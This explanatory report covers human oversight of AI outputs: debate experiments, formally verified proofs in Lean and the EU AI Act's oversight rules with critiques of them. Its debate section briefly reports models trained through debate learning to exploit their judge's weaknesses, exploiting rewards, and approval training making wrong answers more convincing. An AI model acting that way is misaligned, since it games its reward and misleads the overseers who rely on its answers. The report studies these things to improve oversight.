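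A model that argues for the wrong answer half the time is also a weak comparison, because a reviewer at work would normally consult a model that is trying to be right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that used a tougher comparison by letting people freely consult a strong model. Neither study found any overall benefit from adding more structured help. The researchers knew of no published experiment with human judges where a structured protocol beat free consultation with a modern frontier model. Their own protocols were simple and their questions had only two possible answers, so a better debate might still succeed. But an organisation considering debates should first compare them with ordinary chat.

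Replacing the human judge with a weaker model doesn't reliably work either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but accuracy fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that was not quite significant, and from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Stronger debaters may make the judge's task harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden backdoors in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but in every game the overseer succeeded less often as the system it was overseeing grew stronger.

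### Persuasive wrong answers

Training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing, as Wen and colleagues reported in 2024. A reviewer's approval is then weaker evidence that the answer is right, even if the reviewer is as careful as before.

Debate might counteract this by rewarding a model for exposing its rival's tricks. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, presumably because persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 attempts to train models through debate. In one, training with a weaker model as the judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, models trained through debate exploited the reward less than models given standard training with AI feedback. Neither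 result shows how well people would resist debaters trained in this way.

Discussion among judges doesn't always favour the truth. Carro and colleagues gave model judges either true or false background beliefs and had panels of three discuss a debate. When all three judges were copies of the same model, a judge that alone held the true belief switched to the wrong answer in 26% of cases, while a judge that alone held the false belief switched to the right answer in 18%. When the panel combined different models, the lone judge with the true belief switched in 19% of cases and the lone judge with the false belief in 26%. These differences may arise because the models followed some of the instructed beliefs more firmly than others. Even so, an organisation that uses several AI reviewers has good reason to choose different models, since agreement among copies of one model adds little evidence.

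### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check every step of some arguments, so nobody has to judge whether they are convincing. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP that its model Claude had found, and OpenAI released a different one a few hours later. The question, open since 1979, concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both combine products of one number from each row and column, but the determinant subtracts half of the products.

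Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains that there are fast methods for computing the determinant of a grid of numbers. The new proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, any method for computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

Both companies also released their proofs in Lean, a language in which each step must follow from the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Anthropic's version at 73,000 lines and OpenAI's at 440,000. If Lean accepts the proof, a reviewer doesn't need to follow those lines but still needs to check that the formal theorem is the one the paper announces, because Lean tests the proof only against the formal statement.

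For VP ≠ VNP, that means reading the theorem and the definitions it uses, such as what counts as a method and how to count its steps. Suppose someone defined a method as a sequence of additions and forgot multiplication. No such method could compute the permanent, so the theorem would be trivially true. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but that proof would not address Valiant's question.

Other mistakes in a formal statement get caught because they make it impossible to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement but will reject any proof of it. Anthropic's result, titled "VP ≠ VNP over every field" according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old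 Conjecture* (2026), avoids a similar mistake. In some fields, which are a kind of number system, 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant. A proof for those fields has to use a different polynomial. Reviewers therefore have more reason to worry about statements that are too weak than about statements that are too strong, which are often false.

People can easily skip this check. Of the papers in OpenAI's October release, 290 came with Lean code, but Xena reports that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" and looks no further could wrongly assume that it did, just as someone could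 trust an agent's summary because it has a green tick.

A formal statement isn't always short. Lean's standard library, which experts have checked, lacks many of the definitions that advanced mathematics needs. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of that library. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formally proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the best evidence that this statement is right is that it has been proved, since a badly garbled version would probably be false.

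Running the check can also be difficult. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena post reports that the check ran out of memory until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through, so a second, independently written checker is a sensible precaution.

Publishers of such proofs can make the reviewer's job easier. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release with a file that lists the twelve main results, where to find each formal statement and which axioms its proof uses. A reviewer can start with those twelve statements instead of 249 pages. In *Lean Eval*, a benchmark for mathematical AI, people write the formal statements before any model attempts a proof, so the models can't choose an easier theorem, and software alone decides whether they have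 succeeded. Programmers get much the same protection by writing their tests before the agent starts.

Some mathematicians want to understand a proof, not just be told that it is correct. In Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority, because he knows that a theorem is true only after studying the proof. That is a better reason to read a proof for understanding than to read it for errors, since people are much worse than Lean at checking thousands of steps. A sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers from OpenAI's release, none of which had Lean code. In a dialogue on Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow says he isn't the one to check all the details even when a proof has no formal version.

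Most of the work that people review can't be formally proved correct. A computer can check a proof only if someone can state exactly what it should prove, and nobody has an exact definition of a fair exam mark, a good summary or sound legal advice. In science, a computer can check the calculations but not whether the sample was contaminated or whether the model describes the real material. In software, a company can prove that a program subtracts every refund, but only after someone has written that requirement down correctly.

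## The human oversight rules of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. If a company sells software that ranks job applicants, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The recruiter who checks the ranking is the reviewer.

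### What the provider has to make possible

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current official text, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". They can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

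- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

This list covers most of what a reviewer needs to catch an error, but it doesn't explicitly include evidence that could show an output to be wrong. A recruiter could know the software's weaknesses, understand its scores and have a working reject button, yet never see the applications. That would hardly be effective oversight, but a provider who only checked off the items on the list could miss the problem.

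The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirmed 30% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 9%. If each also wrongly rejected 5% of true matches, the pair would lose almost 10% of them. The benefit depends on the two people checking separately, since Skitka's students flying in pairs caught no more errors than those flying alone.

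EU or national law can waive the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, if lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. When police use biometric identification software on recorded material, they still may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on its output, but a hurried review by one officer might satisfy that rule.

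### What the deployer has to provide

Under Article 26 of the Act, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. Otherwise they may organise the work as they like.

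| What affects the catch rate | Who mainly controls it | What Articles 14 and 26 require |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on the screen and effort needed to reject | Provider | Suitable interface tools and the ability to override |
| Information about the system's limits and automation bias | Provider | Reviewers able to understand the limits and stay aware of the bias |
| Reviewers' skill and authority | Deployer | "Necessary" competence, training and authority |
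| Workload and time per case | Deployer | "Necessary support", with no minimum time |
| Tests with planted errors | Either | Nothing explicit |

### Later dates and a draft standard

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For Annex I systems, the date is now August 2, 2028. The EU attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

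Many systems will have even longer to comply. If a high-risk system is on the market before the rules for its category take effect, the Act applies to it only after a significant change to its design. Until then, the provider can keep selling new copies of the same system. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. How long other systems remain exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new underlying AI model as a significant design change. A new model may well be a significant change for the person reviewing the system's output, even if the screen stays the same.

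The amendments also allow the European Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for products covered by other safety laws that protect people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2, 2027. Medical devices are among the products that could qualify.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's broad wording into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Once a reference to such a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. In October 2025, the European standards bodies adopted emergency measures to finish the main AI standards by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

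The standard on human oversight, EN 18229-3, reached public consultation in August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German announcement of the draft, set October 7 as the deadline for comments. The draft's contents list includes requirements for reviewing decisions afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. For biometric identification, it includes ways to keep the human reviewers independent of each other or of the system.

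The draft also has a clause called "Testing for automation bias", which could matter a great deal. But the clause is less than a page long, so it can hardly describe a test in as much detail as the FDA does for medical devices. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British notice of the same draft, describes the draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. An employer that buys hiring software may therefore get less guidance from the draft than the company that sells it does.

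### Why awareness may not be enough

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that the duty to make people aware of automation bias doesn't match its causes, which include the interface, fatigue, workload, training and accountability. A notice about automation bias won't give a recruiter more time if an employer assigns 200 applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each.

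Laux and Ruschemeier think providers must take measures that actually make the bias less likely, because Article 14 demands *effective* oversight. They reject the narrower reading that displaying a warning about the bias would fulfill the duty. The experiments on warnings suggest that such a warning would have a modest effect at best.

Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism is stronger for working conditions than for design. Article 14 requires suitable interface tools, which the provider controls. But automation bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and Article 26 doesn't mention it. They argue that courts could read the two articles together, so that "necessary" training and support would include measures against the bias. That reading seems sensible, but a deployer can't be sure that a court would adopt it.

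Another problem is that Article 14 mentions only the error of relying too much on AI. A provider could reduce automation bias by making the software express doubt about everything, but this would encourage people to reject good outputs as well as bad ones. That would harm the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this to protect human autonomy, and considered wrongly rejecting an AI's advice less serious than wrongly following it. But wrongly rejecting the advice is no less serious for a qualified applicant whom the software correctly recommended and the recruiter turned down.

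Some systems may be exempt from the rules because a person is already involved. A provider can decide that an Annex III system isn't high-risk if, for example, the system checks an assessment that a person has completed and isn't meant to replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. The provider has to document this decision, but no authority has to check it before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may still over-rely on such a system. The experiment with meals supports this objection, because many people who had chosen an ingredient themselves seem to have switched to the AI's wrong one.

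### Proving that someone relied too much on the AI

Regulators will also have trouble enforcing the awareness duty, because awareness is a state of mind and one wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mostly on psychologists, who could examine the information reviewers received and the time stamps on their decisions. Time stamps could expose a recruiter who approved 50 rankings in a minute, but they are less useful for slower decisions.

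To prove that a decision was biased, someone also has to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer's team, in which hiring software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to an interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% minimum for fairness. But inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, so a recruiter could reasonably decide that these numbers alone don't show unfairness. If the recruiter accepts the list, there is no agreed right answer for judging whether they relied too much on the software.

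Planted errors would solve part of this problem. An employer could insert applications in which the software had plainly misread a qualification, and count how many the recruiters corrected. A regulator would then have many decisions with known answers, although these couldn't settle what counts as a fair shortlist. Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to find it too expensive to require for every high-risk system. They propose that the standards should at least refer to current research on how people work with AI, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. A checklist would be cheaper but wouldn't measure what share of errors people catch.

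### Conditions for meaningful oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, pays more attention to the workplace in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and isn't just a formality. Oversight is effective if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Because both definitions require results, having a person sign every decision would not be enough to meet either one.

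The Supervisor's conditions include enough time for each review, fair and stable working conditions, training and support, a clear interface, and reviewers with the right expertise and intentions. The document also discusses audits, checks on samples of decisions, and feedback from the people affected. These conditions fill in much of what Article 26 leaves open, but the document says it offers no legal interpretation, so deployers don't have to follow it.

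It also lists 12 common assumptions about oversight that it describes as flawed, such as that reviewers have the authority to decide and that people and machines work better together. Another is that explainable AI improves oversight, even though the Supervisor also wants decisions to be explainable. The two positions are compatible if explanations are necessary in some cases but not sufficient, which would fit the mixed results of the maze experiments.

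### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green objected more fundamentally in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, and a government can defend a faulty or controversial system by saying that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that person can take the blame instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it.

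Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The agency would then have to let the public review this justification, and could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

Green's claim about what people can do is too strong as a general rule. People corrected most of an AI's errors on bird photos, but the chemotherapy nurses caught none of the clinically wrong orders. This variation is a good reason to adopt his proposal, because a government can't know how well its own reviewers catch errors until it tests them. The proposal could delay useful systems, and testing would be expensive for a small town, though several towns with the same software and similar working conditions could share the cost.

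A common reply is that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Someone refused a loan may want to contest the decision before a person who can listen, change it and take responsibility for it. An appeal can also expose mistakes that a reviewer would not have found alone. If the software has confused an applicant with someone of the same name, the applicant can supply evidence that was missing from the reviewer's screen. Article 26 helps by requiring deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists in decisions about them.

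This is a good argument for letting people appeal, but a weaker one for having someone approve every output. Appeals work only if the person harmed knows that something may be wrong. A rejected applicant might complain, but a woman whose cancer went unnoticed has no reason to. Naming a responsible person also does little good if that person had no realistic chance of catching the error. The Supervisor warns against using reviewers this way and cites Madeleine Elish's comparison with a car's crumple zone, in which the reviewer absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

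EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered a lender's use of the agency's automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that if the lender relied decisively on the score, its decision counts as automated even if an employee had the power to change it. A company could therefore follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

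### Comparison with medical devices

The FDA expects device manufacturers to watch representative users perform every critical task with the finished interface. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act don't mention user testing. Article 9 requires providers to test that high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14, but it doesn't require them to involve representative reviewers or count how many errors those reviewers catch. Langer and colleagues point out that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. A provider might therefore document a stop button, a warning and a training manual without ever having watched a reviewer work.

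The FDA's recommendations have gaps too. They set no minimum share of AI errors that reviewers must catch, and a device test covers error-catching only if the manufacturer has identified it as a critical task. Even so, a manufacturer that follows the recommendations has to watch people use the product, and may discover that they approve wrong outputs.

A similar requirement would fit the AI Act's division of duties. Providers could test the interface with representative reviewers before selling it, and deployers could plant errors to check whether the result holds in their own workplace. Both tests would be necessary, because an employer can undo the benefits of a well-tested interface by doubling each reviewer's caseload.
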